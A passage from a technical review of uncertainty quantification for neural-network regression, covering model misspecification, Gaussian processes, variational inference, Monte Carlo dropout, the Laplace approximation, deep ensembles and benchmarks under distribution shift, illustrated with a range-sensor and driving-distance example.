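Suppose the sensor's response flattens at long range, so that the true distance is $x + 0.01x^3$. At a reading of 1, this is 1.01 m, which nine tests with a noise of 1 m can't distinguish from 1 m. At a reading of 10, it is 20 m, well outside the interval, because the posterior gives some probability to every possible slope but none to a curve. More bench tests would narrow the interval around the wrong distance. With 900 tests and the same average, the slope has a variance of 0.0011 and the interval at 10 shrinks to 10.0 ± 2.1 m.

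The posterior variance, $1/(1+\sum x_i^2)$, also depends only on the inputs, so it would still be 0.1 if the nine measured distances were scattered over 10 m. Estimating the noise variance from the data would detect that scatter, but it would miss the bend, which causes no scatter at a reading of 1.

### When every function in the family is wrong

A model is misspecified if no value of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews how the posterior then concentrates, as data accumulate, on the parameter value whose distribution is closest to the real one in Kullback–Leibler divergence (the expected difference in log probability). More data reduce the influence of a poor prior but generally don't correct misspecification.

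The stated uncertainty about the parameters also becomes unreliable when the model is misspecified. If the model is correct and the dataset is large, a 95% credible interval, which holds 95% of the posterior probability, contains the true parameter in about 95% of repeated datasets. But suppose the noise in the bench tests has a standard deviation of 2 m instead of the 1 m the model assumes. Over many repetitions of the nine tests, the estimated slope would have a variance of 0.36, while the posterior variance would be 0.1 every time.

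One remedy Jewson describes is to raise the likelihood to a power $w$ below 1, which gives the data less weight and produces a tempered posterior. For the noisy bench tests, $w = 1/4$ has the same effect on the slope as assuming the correct noise variance of 4, and the posterior variance rises to 0.31. But tempering can't correct the prediction for the bent sensor. At $w = 0$, which ignores the data, the interval at a reading of 10 is 0 ± 19.7 m, and no value of $w$ between 0 and 1 gives an interval that reaches 20 m.

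*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) compares the standard posterior with an alternative designed to predict well. In toy regressions whose data came from outside the assumed model family, the standard posterior narrowed to a single "least bad" parameter value as the dataset grew, while the alternative stayed spread out. A difference between the two is therefore a sign that the model may be misspecified. This difference is harder to detect in models with many parameters, and it can appear only if the data show the misfit, which the bench tests do not.

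### Gaussian processes

The obvious way to reduce misspecification is a larger family of functions. A Gaussian process puts a prior directly on functions, without choosing a formula such as a straight line. Its values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, and a kernel $k(x, x')$ specifies the covariance between the values at two inputs. A common choice is

$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

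where $s^2$ is the prior variance at every input and $\ell$, the length scale, sets how quickly two function values become unrelated as their inputs move apart. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, $k_*$ the vector of kernel values between the new input $x_*$ and the training inputs, $\mathbf{y}$ the vector of training targets and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. For a prior mean of zero, the posterior mean and variance of the function at $x_*$ are

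$$\mu_* = k_*^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_*.$$

The variance is the prior variance minus a reduction due to the data. Far from all training inputs, $k_*$ is close to zero, so the variance returns to its prior value $s^2$ and the mean to the prior mean. The table shows this for a single observation, with $s^2 = 1$ and a noise variance of 0.1.

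| Distance from the observation | Variance with $\ell = 1$ | Variance with $\ell = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Both columns use the same observation, but at a distance of 2 the variance is almost back to its prior value with one kernel and less than a third of that value with the other. Engineers usually pick the length scale that makes the training data most probable. If the function varies slowly in sunshine, this gives a long length scale and a low variance in nearby regions without data, even if the function varies quickly there. As with the straight line, the targets don't appear in the variance formula, so they can affect the variance only through the choice of $s^2$, $\ell$ and $\sigma^2$.

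The return to the prior also limits how large the uncertainty can get. Suppose a distance model has a prior mean of 40 m and a prior standard deviation of 20 m. For an image unlike any in the training set, the 95% interval for the underlying function is about 1 m to 79 m, which excludes an obstacle at 100 m. The straight line, which is also a Gaussian process, with kernel $xx'$, has no such limit because its prior variance grows with the square of the input. The kernel therefore determines how fast the uncertainty grows and whether and where it levels off. In a toy regression by Haußmann and colleagues, a Gaussian process and three other methods all had close to the correct coverage within the range of the training data, but all deviated clearly when the test included inputs outside that range.

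The exact formulas for a Gaussian process require inverting a matrix with one row per training example, and the computing time grows with the cube of the number of examples. For 200,000 driving frames, the matrix has 40 billion entries. A Gaussian process on images also needs a kernel that measures how similar two scenes are, and comparing pixels doesn't do this well. Researchers studying neural networks therefore use Gaussian processes mostly as a reference on small problems. They suit this because a Bayesian neural network approaches a Gaussian process as its layers become very wide.

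### Sampling and variational inference

Nobody can compute the predictive integral exactly for a network with millions of parameters. Most methods instead sample parameter settings from the posterior or a substitute for it, run the network once with each, and apply the law of total variance to the results.

The *Theory Guide* for the software library Lightning UQ Box suggests 5 to 50 samples per prediction for one such method. If the predicted means follow a bell curve, an estimate of their standard deviation is typically off by about a third with five samples and about a tenth with 50. To get the smaller error, a car must run the network 50 times per image.

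Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples from the posterior itself. It treats the parameters as the position of a ball on a landscape that is low where the posterior probability is high. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, follows its path for several steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for errors in the simulated path. Over a long run, the accepted points are a sample from the exact posterior. But every step requires the gradient over the entire training set, which takes too much computation for large problems. Variants that use a random part of the data at each step need less computation but introduce a bias. Gillis and Trappenberg describe full-data runs as the gold standard and report that approximations requiring little computation often differ from them substantially.

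Variational inference replaces the sampling by optimisation. The engineer chooses a simple family of distributions $q(\theta)$ and finds the member closest to the posterior by maximising

$$E_{q}[\log p(D \mid \theta)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)).$$

The first term rewards fitting the data, and the second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises moving away from the prior. Ordinary gradient training can optimise this objective. The usual approximation is the mean-field family, which gives each parameter an independent Gaussian. This doubles the number of parameters, because each Gaussian needs a mean and a variance.

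Independence is a strong restriction, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose predictions for clear scenes depend on the sum $w_1 + w_2$, while predictions for foggy scenes depend on $w_1$ alone. Both weights have a prior variance of 1, and the training data, all from clear scenes, amount to one measurement of the sum with a noise variance of 0.01. In the exact posterior, each weight has a standard deviation of 0.71, but if one is too high the other is too low, so the sum has a standard deviation of only 0.10. A mean-field distribution can't represent this correlation, so to keep the sum precise, the best approximation gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.10. The uncertainty is then slightly too large in clear scenes (0.14 instead of 0.10) but seven times too small in fog, which a test on clear scenes would not reveal.

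A second bias arises because the posterior of a large network has many separate regions of plausible parameters, and a single Gaussian tends to fit only one of them. Gillis and Trappenberg cite this as one reason variational methods underestimate epistemic uncertainty. Separately trained networks can end up in different regions, so some researchers interpret ensembles as approximate Bayesian inference.

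### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, was first used to reduce overfitting. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on when the network is in use. The network processes the same image many times, each time with different units switched off, and the variance of the outputs is used as the epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that this amounts to variational inference with an unusual family of distributions, in which random on-off switches multiply fixed weights. The method works with any network trained with dropout and adds only the repeated passes.

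The main objection is that the engineer sets the dropout rate, and the rate largely determines the spread. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, analysed a network whose output is the sum of $K$ weights, each dropped with probability $p$. Trained with squared error on targets with average $\bar{y}$, its output has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \frac{K p (1-p)\,\bar{y}^2}{(K - Kp + p)^2}.$$

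This formula includes neither the number of training examples nor their noise. A test with 500 weights and 3,200 targets that averaged 10 confirmed this. For comparison, the epistemic variance of an average is the variance of the targets divided by the number of targets.

| Standard deviation of the targets | Correct epistemic variance | Dropout variance at rate 0.2 | Dropout variance at rate 0.5 |
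|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.058 | 0.214 |
| 10 | 0.031 | 0.076 | 0.249 |

The correct value rises a hundredfold from the first row to the second, while the dropout variance hardly changes. Raising the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 more than triples the dropout variance, even with the same data. The formula also contains the square of the average target, so a network that predicts 80 m would have twice the standard deviation of one that predicts 40 m, regardless of how much data supports each prediction. Verdoja and Kyrki also found that the spread grew with the predicted value in larger, non-linear networks. They suggest not using dropout in the last layers when the outputs vary widely, as distances do.

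Osband and colleagues proved that, for any architecture with a fixed dropout rate and regularization, repeating every training example leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. For the range sensor, nine further tests with the same results would lower the posterior variance of the slope from 0.10 to 0.05, but they would not change a dropout network's distribution.

Practitioners usually tune the dropout rate on data, by trial and error or during training. Osband and colleagues accept that tuning improves the approximation with enough data, but note that there is no guarantee of how quickly it does so or how close it comes to exact inference. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) adds that each layer may need its own rate, with no firm rule for finding it. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022) point out in *Confident Neural Network Regression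 with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* that even a tuned rate can't be adjusted locally. An engineer who raises it to widen the intervals in fog also widens them in sunshine.

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) show the effect in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*. They fitted a wavy curve to 15, 50 or 150 points, leaving a gap in the middle of the input range. A Gaussian process and a small network with posterior sampling both gave wider intervals in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the dropout network's intervals had nearly the same width everywhere. In a version with two inputs and a hole in the training data, the dropout network's variance stayed constant across the hole, although its errors there were large. These were small artificial problems with one dropout rate, and the researchers say that rejecting the method altogether would take more experiments.

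Dropout can still be useful for ranking cases by uncertainty. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found that dropout's epistemic scores fell within a narrow range. That may be good enough for picking out the most uncertain case, but not when the size of the score matters, as it does in a braking calculation.

### Between clusters of training data

The constant width in the gap has a mathematical explanation, at least for small networks. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. In the dropout case they assume that the inputs themselves are never dropped. The output variance at input $x$ is then

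$$\mathrm{Var}(f(x)) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(w_i)\,\max(0, a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}(b),$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the signal entering unit $i$, $w_i$ is the unit's output weight and $b$ is a constant term. Each $a_i$ changes linearly with $x$, so each squared term is convex, which means that it never bulges upwards between two points. A sum of convex terms is convex too. If the variance is low at two clusters of training data, it must therefore be low everywhere on the line between them. For mean-field networks, the proof gives a slightly looser limit on certain lines, where the variance can't exceed the sum of the variances at the two ends.

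These limits apply to every distribution in the family, so no choice of prior or training procedure can remove them. Correlated weights would add negative terms to the sum, which would allow a bulge. The two-weight example lacks this compensation.

A convex variance can be correct, as it is for the range sensor, whose exact variance is $1 + 0.1x^2$. To show that the approximation was at fault, Foong, Burt and colleagues compared it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the same network and with the Gaussian process that very wide networks approach. Both gave a markedly larger variance between two clusters of data, where the mean-field and dropout networks were as confident as they were at the data.

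Researchers disagree about whether depth solves the problem. The same paper proves that with two hidden layers, both families can represent any continuous mean and variance. In its experiments, however, training often failed to find such solutions, and deeper networks remained overconfident between clusters. *Liberty or Depth* (2020) interprets the proof more optimistically and reports that deeper mean-field networks become more uncertain in the gap, though not as much as with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Neither result justifies assuming that a deep network's intervals will widen in, for example, light fog when the training set has clear scenes and dense fog but nothing in between.

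### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network. It treats the trained parameters $\hat\theta$ as the peak of the posterior and fits a Gaussian centered there, whose log density has the same curvature as the log posterior at that point. A sharper peak gives a smaller variance. For the range sensor, the second derivative of the log posterior is −10, so the variance is 1/10. This result is exact because that posterior is Gaussian.

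For a network, the curvature is a matrix with one row and one column per parameter. A million parameters give $10^{12}$ entries, and inverting the matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. Engineers therefore simplify the matrix or apply the method only to the last layer. The last-layer version leaves out uncertainty about the features the earlier layers compute. The approximation is also local, like a mean-field Gaussian, and doesn't cover other regions of plausible parameters.

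Drawing samples from the fitted Gaussian often gives poor predictions, because the network can behave very differently a short way from the peak. A better option replaces the network by its tangent at $\hat\theta$. The predictive variance is then

$$\sigma^2 + g(x)^\top \Sigma\, g(x),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the Gaussian and $g(x)$ states how much the prediction changes with each parameter. For the range sensor, $g(x)$ is $x$ and the formula becomes $1 + 0.1x^2$ again.

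Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested this version on standard regression datasets. For each input variable, they sorted the cases by its value and used the middle third for testing. These gap splits placed the test cases between two groups of training cases. On random splits, mean-field inference and the linearised Laplace approximation performed best. On the gap splits, mean-field inference failed on two datasets about as badly as a plain network with no epistemic uncertainty, whose average log-likelihood was dozens or hundreds of nats below that of linearised Laplace. Linearised Laplace was the only method that did well on the random splits and avoided such failures on the gap splits.

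The random splits that most benchmarks use did not reveal the failure, so testing matters as much as the choice of method. The networks were small, with 50 units per layer, and used smooth activation functions because ReLUs caused problems for the linearised version. The result therefore doesn't directly apply to a large vision network with a last-layer approximation.

### Averaging class probabilities

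Bayesian averaging has a more limited effect on a classifier than on a regression model. The average probability of "pedestrian" always lies between the lowest and highest values that the plausible networks give. Networks that give 95%, 80% and 50% average to 75%, but if they all give 99.7% for a foggy scene, the average is also 99.7%. In regression, the combined variance can exceed that of every single model. In the earlier example, the three models predict 34 m, 40 m and 46 m, each with a noise variance of 4, and the total variance is 28. This total has no upper limit, because the functions can keep diverging as inputs move away from the data.

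Regression therefore depends more than classification on correctly estimating how much the plausible networks disagree. Haußmann and colleagues trained classifiers on two interlocking half-moons of points with the centre removed. Mean-field inference had the same calibration error as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (0.032, against 0.066 for a plain network), even though it attributed the uncertainty in the missing centre to overlap between the classes instead of a lack of data. The mistake did little harm because probabilities near 50% express doubt whatever its source. But if a distance network's noise output stays at 2 m in a gap in the training data, and the approximation also misses the spread of the means there, the predicted interval will be too narrow.

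## What does disagreement between the members of an ensemble measure?

A deep ensemble combines a few networks trained separately on the same task. Its uncertainty estimate grows where the networks disagree. That disagreement shows how much a prediction depends on chance during training, but networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong prediction.

### Training and combining the members

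*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* describes the standard procedure and recommends five members. Each member is a mean-variance network trained with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. The members have the same architecture and use the whole training set, but each starts from different random parameters and trains on the examples in a different random order. Giving each member its own random resample of the data (bagging) made the results worse. A resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so each member learns from fewer distinct examples.

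If member $m$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$ for an image, the ensemble of $M$ members states

$$\mu_* = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mu_m, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (\mu_m-\mu_*)^2.$$

By the law of total variance, the first term of $\sigma_*^2$ is the aleatoric part and the second, the spread of the means, is the epistemic part. If five members predict 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 m, each with a variance of 4 m², the ensemble mean is 40 m. The spread is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2 m², so the total variance is 6 m². The standard deviation is 2.45 m and the 95% interval is 40 ± 4.8 m, compared with 40 ± 3.9 m for the middle member alone.

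Five-member ensembles matched or beat the published log-likelihoods of Monte Carlo dropout on each of ten standard regression datasets, within sampling error. Their predictions were sometimes less accurate. On a dataset of building energy use, their root mean square error was 2.09, against 1.66 for dropout. The paper attributes this to training for likelihood instead of squared error.

### Errors that the members share

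If a bias adds 10 m to every prediction, the members predict 48 to 52 m. The spread is still 2 and the total variance still 6, so the ensemble's prediction is 50 ± 4.8 m. The predicted chance that the obstacle is nearer than 35 m, the car's stopping distance, falls from 2% to less than one in a billion.

Such a bias can come from anything the members have in common. If the laser used for the training labels overestimates the distance to dark cars, every member learns the same overestimate. If the architecture favours vertical position as a cue to distance, a change in camera height biases every member's estimates in the same direction.

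An identity shows exactly what the spread measures. For any true distance $y$,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (\mu_m-y)^2 - (\mu_*-y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (\mu_m-\mu_*)^2.$$

The left side is the members' average squared error minus the squared error of their mean. If the obstacle is at 40 m, the original members have an average squared error of 2 and their mean has an error of zero. For the biased members, the two figures are 102 and 100, so the difference is 2 in both cases. The spread therefore equals the improvement from averaging and is unrelated to the error that remains. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) use the classification version of this identity and note that the regression version has long been known.

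The variance outputs can reflect a shared bias, but only if the bias shows up in the training data. Suppose strong regularization leaves every member 10 m off on a group of training images with correct labels. The variance outputs for such images then approach 4 + 100 = 104, and the interval widens to about ±20 m. The interval is wide enough, but the extra variance counts as noise. *Position* shows this with an artificial curve that has a hard-to-learn region with almost no noise. The ensemble fitted that region poorly, and its outputs gave high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty. An engineer reading those outputs might buy a better sensor when the network needed better training. With wrong labels or a moved camera, the training data contain no sign of the error, so neither uncertainty term increases.

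### The same data can give the same answer

In the range sensor example from the previous section, the ensemble members agree exactly even though the slope is uncertain. The engineer fits the slope to nine bench tests by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on large slopes. This loss has a single minimum, at 0.9, and five fits from random starting points all reach it, so their disagreement is zero at every reading. Under the exact posterior, the slope has a variance of 0.1, which gives a standard deviation of 3.2 m at a reading of 10.

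To reproduce the posterior, the engineer has to vary something other than the starting point. For each fit, suppose the engineer draws a random slope $a$ from the prior, penalises distance from $a$ instead of from zero, and adds fresh noise $n_i$ with variance 1 to each of the nine targets. The fitted slope is then

$$\theta = \frac{a + 9 + \sum_{i=1}^{9} n_i}{10},$$

with mean 0.9 and variance (1 + 9)/100 = 0.1, exactly as in the posterior. Nine tenths of this variance comes from noise in the data and one tenth from the prior.

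Neural networks disagree after ordinary training because their loss has many minima and different starting points lead to different ones. But nothing guarantees that the size of this disagreement matches the epistemic uncertainty. Young proves a version of this for classification. If the training objective determines the prediction, all members converge to it and their disagreement falls below the epistemic uncertainty. If it doesn't, the disagreement is noise from the random starting parameters, and its scale is set by a training parameter that the engineer chose for other reasons. Practical ensembles lie between these two cases.

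For some architectures, the members hardly disagree. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested ensembles of networks that process data on graphs, such as linked sensors. In regression, the epistemic variance was tiny compared with the aleatoric variance. Even under covariate shift, where errors grew, the ensemble improved the negative log-likelihood by less than 3%. On one dataset, a Gaussian process with much higher estimated epistemic uncertainty scored better, so the members' agreement did not mean that little was left to learn.

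### How much the spread leaves out

Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, trained ten networks on 200 noisy points from a known curve. The intervals for new observations had almost perfect coverage, but the 95% intervals for the curve itself, based on the spread of the members' predictions alone, contained it in fewer than 60% of the test cases. Their extension treats the weights of each member's last layer as uncertain and adds the resulting variance to the spread. The extended intervals contained the curve everywhere and were, if anything, too wide.

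A test on real data would not have revealed the problem, because the noise was much larger than the error in the curve. On a dataset about toxicity to water fleas, the extension raised the epistemic variance from 3% to 9% of the aleatoric variance. This widened the total interval by about 3%, and its coverage stayed at 95.4%. The difference matters when noise averages out, as when a car combines estimates from many images of the same obstacle. Combining them reduces the pixel noise, but not an error in the function that all the estimates rely on.

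Sluijterman and colleagues separate the two sources of error. In their model, each member's prediction is the true value plus an error that all members share because they saw the same noisy targets, plus an error of its own from random training. The variance of the ensemble's mean is then

$$\sigma^2_{\text{data}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{training}}}{M}.$$

Adding members reduces only the training variance. For simulated data based on concrete strength, they estimated a data variance of 6.0 and a training variance of 6.5. The mean of five members would therefore have a variance of 7.3 (6.0 + 6.5/5), while the spread of the five members would average 5.2. The spread omits the data variance but overstates how much training variance remains in the mean, because it isn't divided by five. These errors partly cancel, which may help explain why ensembles often do reasonably well.

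Their remedy, the bootstrapped deep ensemble, estimates the data variance directly. It saves a copy of each network when 70% of its training is complete, then repeats the last 30% from that copy with new targets drawn from the network's own predicted distributions. The difference between the original and retrained networks' predictions shows how much the prediction would have changed if the noise in the targets had been different. Starting from the saved copy keeps the retrained network near the same minimum as the original, so little of the difference comes from randomness in training.

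The test measured the coverage of 80% confidence intervals separately at every input, using 100 simulated versions of each of eight datasets. The bootstrapped version had better coverage on seven of the eight. For concrete strength, the typical gap between actual coverage and 80% was 16 percentage points with bootstrapping and 29 without it. At some inputs all members shared a large bias, and both methods had poor coverage there. Bootstrapping doesn't correct a shared bias, because new targets drawn from a biased network reproduce it.

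How much the data contribute depends on the problem. In a simulation based on protein structures, the data variance was the larger part with fewer than 5,000 training examples and remained substantial with many more. By contrast, *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) found that random training accounted for most of the epistemic uncertainty in classification. Its measure is based on entropy, and its theory assumes that some setting of the model's parameters is exactly right, which excludes one source of shared bias. The result is therefore weak evidence about a distance model trained on a few hundred foggy scenes.

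*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger regression test from engineering, using five networks trained to replace slow simulations of air flow around cars. The networks predict the pressure and three components of friction at each point of the car's surface. They had no variance output, so the intervals came only from the spread of their predictions. On new cars of the same body style, the 95% intervals covered 68% of the true values.

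These simulations contain no random noise, so every error comes from the learned function. If the members' errors had been independent, the error of their mean would have been smaller than the spread. Instead, the root mean square ratio of error to stated standard deviation was about 3, which implies that the five networks shared nearly all of the error.

Multiplying the standard deviations by constants between 2.6 and 3.4, fitted on 100 held-out cars, raised coverage to 95%. Averaged over four quantities, coverage stayed at about 95% on two body styles absent from training. But on estate cars, one of the new styles, the pressure error was 35% larger than on the original style, while the stated uncertainty was only 11% larger. The spread flagged most estate cars as unfamiliar but barely distinguished the other new style, which looks more like the training cars, from the original.

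### The dispute over the Bayesian reading

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* presents its method as non-Bayesian. Bayesian averaging assumes that one function in the family is correct and gives it more weight as data accumulate. An ensemble keeps combining several functions, which can be better when none of them is correct.

Others regard ensembles as approximate Bayesian inference, because separately trained members can reach different regions of the posterior. Hoffmann and Elster state the assumptions this requires. The penalty on large parameters acts as a Gaussian prior, each trained network sits at a local peak of the posterior, and the ensemble replaces the posterior with equally weighted, zero-width spikes at those peaks. The range sensor's posterior has only one peak, so this approximation gives a single slope of 0.9 with no uncertainty.

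Sluijterman and colleagues object that none of these interpretations explains why the intervals should have the right coverage. Abe and colleagues tested one consequence of the Bayesian interpretation on ensembles of image classifiers. They compared familiar images with images from other sources, matching the two groups by the individual members' average uncertainty. When they ran exact Bayesian inference on a small problem, disagreement was still higher on unfamiliar inputs after such matching. In the ensembles, disagreement was nearly the same for both groups. They conclude that one should not treat the members as samples from the posterior.

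That experiment may not carry over to regression. Classifiers that each give one class a probability near 100% can't disagree much unless those classes differ, so individual uncertainty and disagreement are linked. In regression, a member can predict a variance of 4 m² whether the other members' predictions are 1 m or 20 m from its own.

### Would one larger network do as well?

Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four image classifiers with a single wider network. Both had a Brier score (a squared error for probabilities) of about 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. The ensemble and the wider network improved on a single small network for mostly the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the familiar set and 0.76 on the new one. Abe and colleagues consider ensembles a reliable way to improve a network, but found no reason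 beyond convenience to prefer an ensemble to a well-chosen larger model.

All of this evidence comes from classification, where a larger network still outputs a probability for every class. A larger regression network trained with squared error outputs only one number. Adding a variance output gives an uncertainty estimate, but, as shown earlier, the training loss does not determine that output where there are no data. The larger network might match the ensemble's accuracy, but it does not provide a spread of means.

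Larger members may also disagree less. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that disagreement collapses when each member is itself an ensemble, and finds a similar effect in wider networks. It proposes that a large network acts internally like an average of many smaller ones. If each of the five members in the 40 m example were the average of four independent networks, the expected spread would fall from 2 to 0.5, but a shared bias of 10 m would not change. Switching to larger networks could therefore reduce the epistemic uncertainty by more than it reduces the error.

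### Cost and cheaper variants

An ensemble of five networks needs five times the training, storage and computation per image of a single network. The members can run in parallel, which saves time but doesn't reduce the hardware needed. Once trained, the ensemble can still need less computation than Monte Carlo dropout, for which Tangsali and colleagues ran one network 20 times per case. Gillis and Trappenberg report diminishing returns beyond five members.

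Most cheaper variants share parameters or training between members. The table follows Gillis and Trappenberg's survey, which draws mainly on classification.

| Variant | Where the members come from | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensemble | Copies saved during one training run, as the learning rate repeatedly rises and falls | Usually all from one region of parameters |
| SWAG | Samples from a Gaussian fitted to the last part of one training run | One region only |
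| BatchEnsemble | One shared set of weights, rescaled slightly for each member | Members almost identical in behaviour |
| Last-layer ensemble | Several output layers on one shared network | No disagreement about the shared features |

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so five separate copies need five million. BatchEnsemble stores one shared copy plus 2,000 numbers per member, about 1.01 million in total. But the members differ only in those 2,000 numbers, and training pushes them all in the same direction.

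For regression, Hoffmann and Elster's extension also works with a single trained network and requires no retraining. In a second simulation, its 95% intervals contained the true function about 70% of the time with one network and more than 80% in almost every setting with several networks.

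## How do the estimates fail when the data shift?

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) used only classifiers in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, the best-known test of uncertainty estimates under distribution shift. They trained the classifiers on photographs, text and online advertisements, then gave them data that differed more and more from the training data. For the photographs, they used 16 kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur, at five levels of severity. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as severity increased. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean held-out images, worked on clean test images but not on heavily corrupted ones. Ensembles stayed best calibrated at high severity, and five members gave most of the benefit.

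Comparable tests for regression followed in 2023 and 2026. They confirmed that uncertainty estimates calibrated on held-out data are no longer calibrated after a large shift, but ensembles had only a small and inconsistent advantage.

### Why regression can fail further

A blurred photograph of a cat still belongs to one of the classifier's classes. Softmax gives that class some probability, and a list of all the classes would always include the right answer. Ovadia and colleagues also used images that belonged to none of the classes. These images have no correct label, so the researchers could only check whether confidence dropped, and often it didn't.

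A regression target can have a correct value outside the range of the training data. For example, an obstacle may be 100 m away when the training labels stopped at 80 m. The model's error can then be arbitrarily large, and no finite interval is guaranteed to contain the true value. Coverage can even fall to zero: if a model's predictions level off at 80 m and its intervals extend 5 m to each side, they miss every obstacle beyond 85 m.

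An interval can also have the right width but be centred on the wrong value. Suppose a model's errors are Gaussian and its 95% intervals are correct, and then a shift raises every true value by one standard deviation of those errors. The intervals then cover 83% of the true values. They cover 48% after a shift of two standard deviations and 2% after a shift of four.

### Images from new hospitals and countries

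*How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) introduces a benchmark of eight image datasets. Two of the datasets are synthetic, and four of the six real ones are medical. In each dataset, the test images come from different conditions than the training and validation images. All the models use the same network architecture and predict a single number from a 64 × 64 pixel image.

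Gustafsson and colleagues tested five methods that always return an interval. One is a plain network whose intervals all have the same width, set from its errors on validation images. The others are an ensemble of five plain networks, a mean-variance network, an ensemble of five mean-variance networks (the Gaussian ensemble) and quantile regression. For each method, they widened or narrowed all intervals by the same amount at both ends, so that the intervals contained the true value for exactly 90% of the validation images. This coverage should stay near 90% on the test images if the data don't shift, and on two control datasets without shift it was between 89.9% and 91.2% for all five methods.

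One synthetic task was to count the cells in a microscope image. The training images showed 50 to 150 cells and the test images 1 to 200. Coverage fell to 59% for the Gaussian ensemble and to between 50% and 55% for the other four methods. About half of the test images had counts within the training range. If coverage on those images stayed at 90%, they contributed 45 percentage points to the overall figure, so the Gaussian ensemble covered only about 27% of the images outside that range and the plain ensemble about 10%.

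Another task was to estimate the angle of a chair, with training angles from 15° to 75° and test angles from 0° to 90°. Four of the five methods had a coverage of 61% or 62%. The familiar angles would account for 60%, which implies that coverage on the unfamiliar angles was roughly 5%. Overall coverage was higher, between 66% and 75%, when the angles left out of training were in the middle of the range (30° to 60°) instead of at its ends.

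The table shows the coverage of the 90% intervals on the six sets of real images.

| Quantity and shift | Plain network, constant width | Plain ensemble | Mean-variance network | Gaussian ensemble | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth from satellite images, other African countries | 87% | 87% | 84% | 87% | 82% |
| Volume of a heart chamber, filled instead of contracted | 60% | 71% | 73% | 80% | 71% |
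| Tumour area in brain scans, other patients | 89% | 88% | 87% | 87% | 88% |
| Area of skin lesions, Australia instead of Austria | 71% | 74% | 80% | 82% | 72% |
| Area of cell nuclei, slides from another institution | 84% | 81% | 59% | 55% | 68% |
| Area of buildings, rural Austria instead of US cities | 64% | 77% | 70% | 81% | 76% |

No method reached 90% coverage on any of the six datasets. The brain scans are weak evidence of failure because Gustafsson and colleagues divided the patients at random. The roughly 6,000 validation images are slices of only about 100 scans, so chance could explain a shortfall of a few percentage points. Most of the shortfalls on the other datasets are too large to be explained by chance.

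The Gaussian ensemble had the best coverage for hearts, skin lesions and buildings, and the worst for nuclei. On the validation slides, its intervals for nuclei were wider on average than the constant ones (1,109 against 994 pixels). Yet on the new slides, its intervals covered 55% of the true values, while the constant ones covered 84%. Gustafsson and colleagues have no explanation for this. Averaged over the six datasets, the two ensembles covered 79% and 80% of the true values, and the other three methods covered 76%.

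The benchmark includes versions of the cell and chair tasks with three intermediate ranges of test values, and coverage fell with each increase in the shift. Repeating most of the tests with 80% and 95% intervals gave similar results.

### Engineering data at three degrees of shift

Engineering datasets often contain a variable that measures how far a test case lies from the training data, which image datasets rarely do. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) uses such variables to test 12 methods on seven public datasets. All the methods produce nominal 95% intervals.

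At the lowest degree, training and test cases are a random split of the same data. The middle degree is a mild shift, which for most datasets works as follows. If a case lies $z$ standard deviations above the average of the shift variable, it goes into the training data with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1.5z}}.$$

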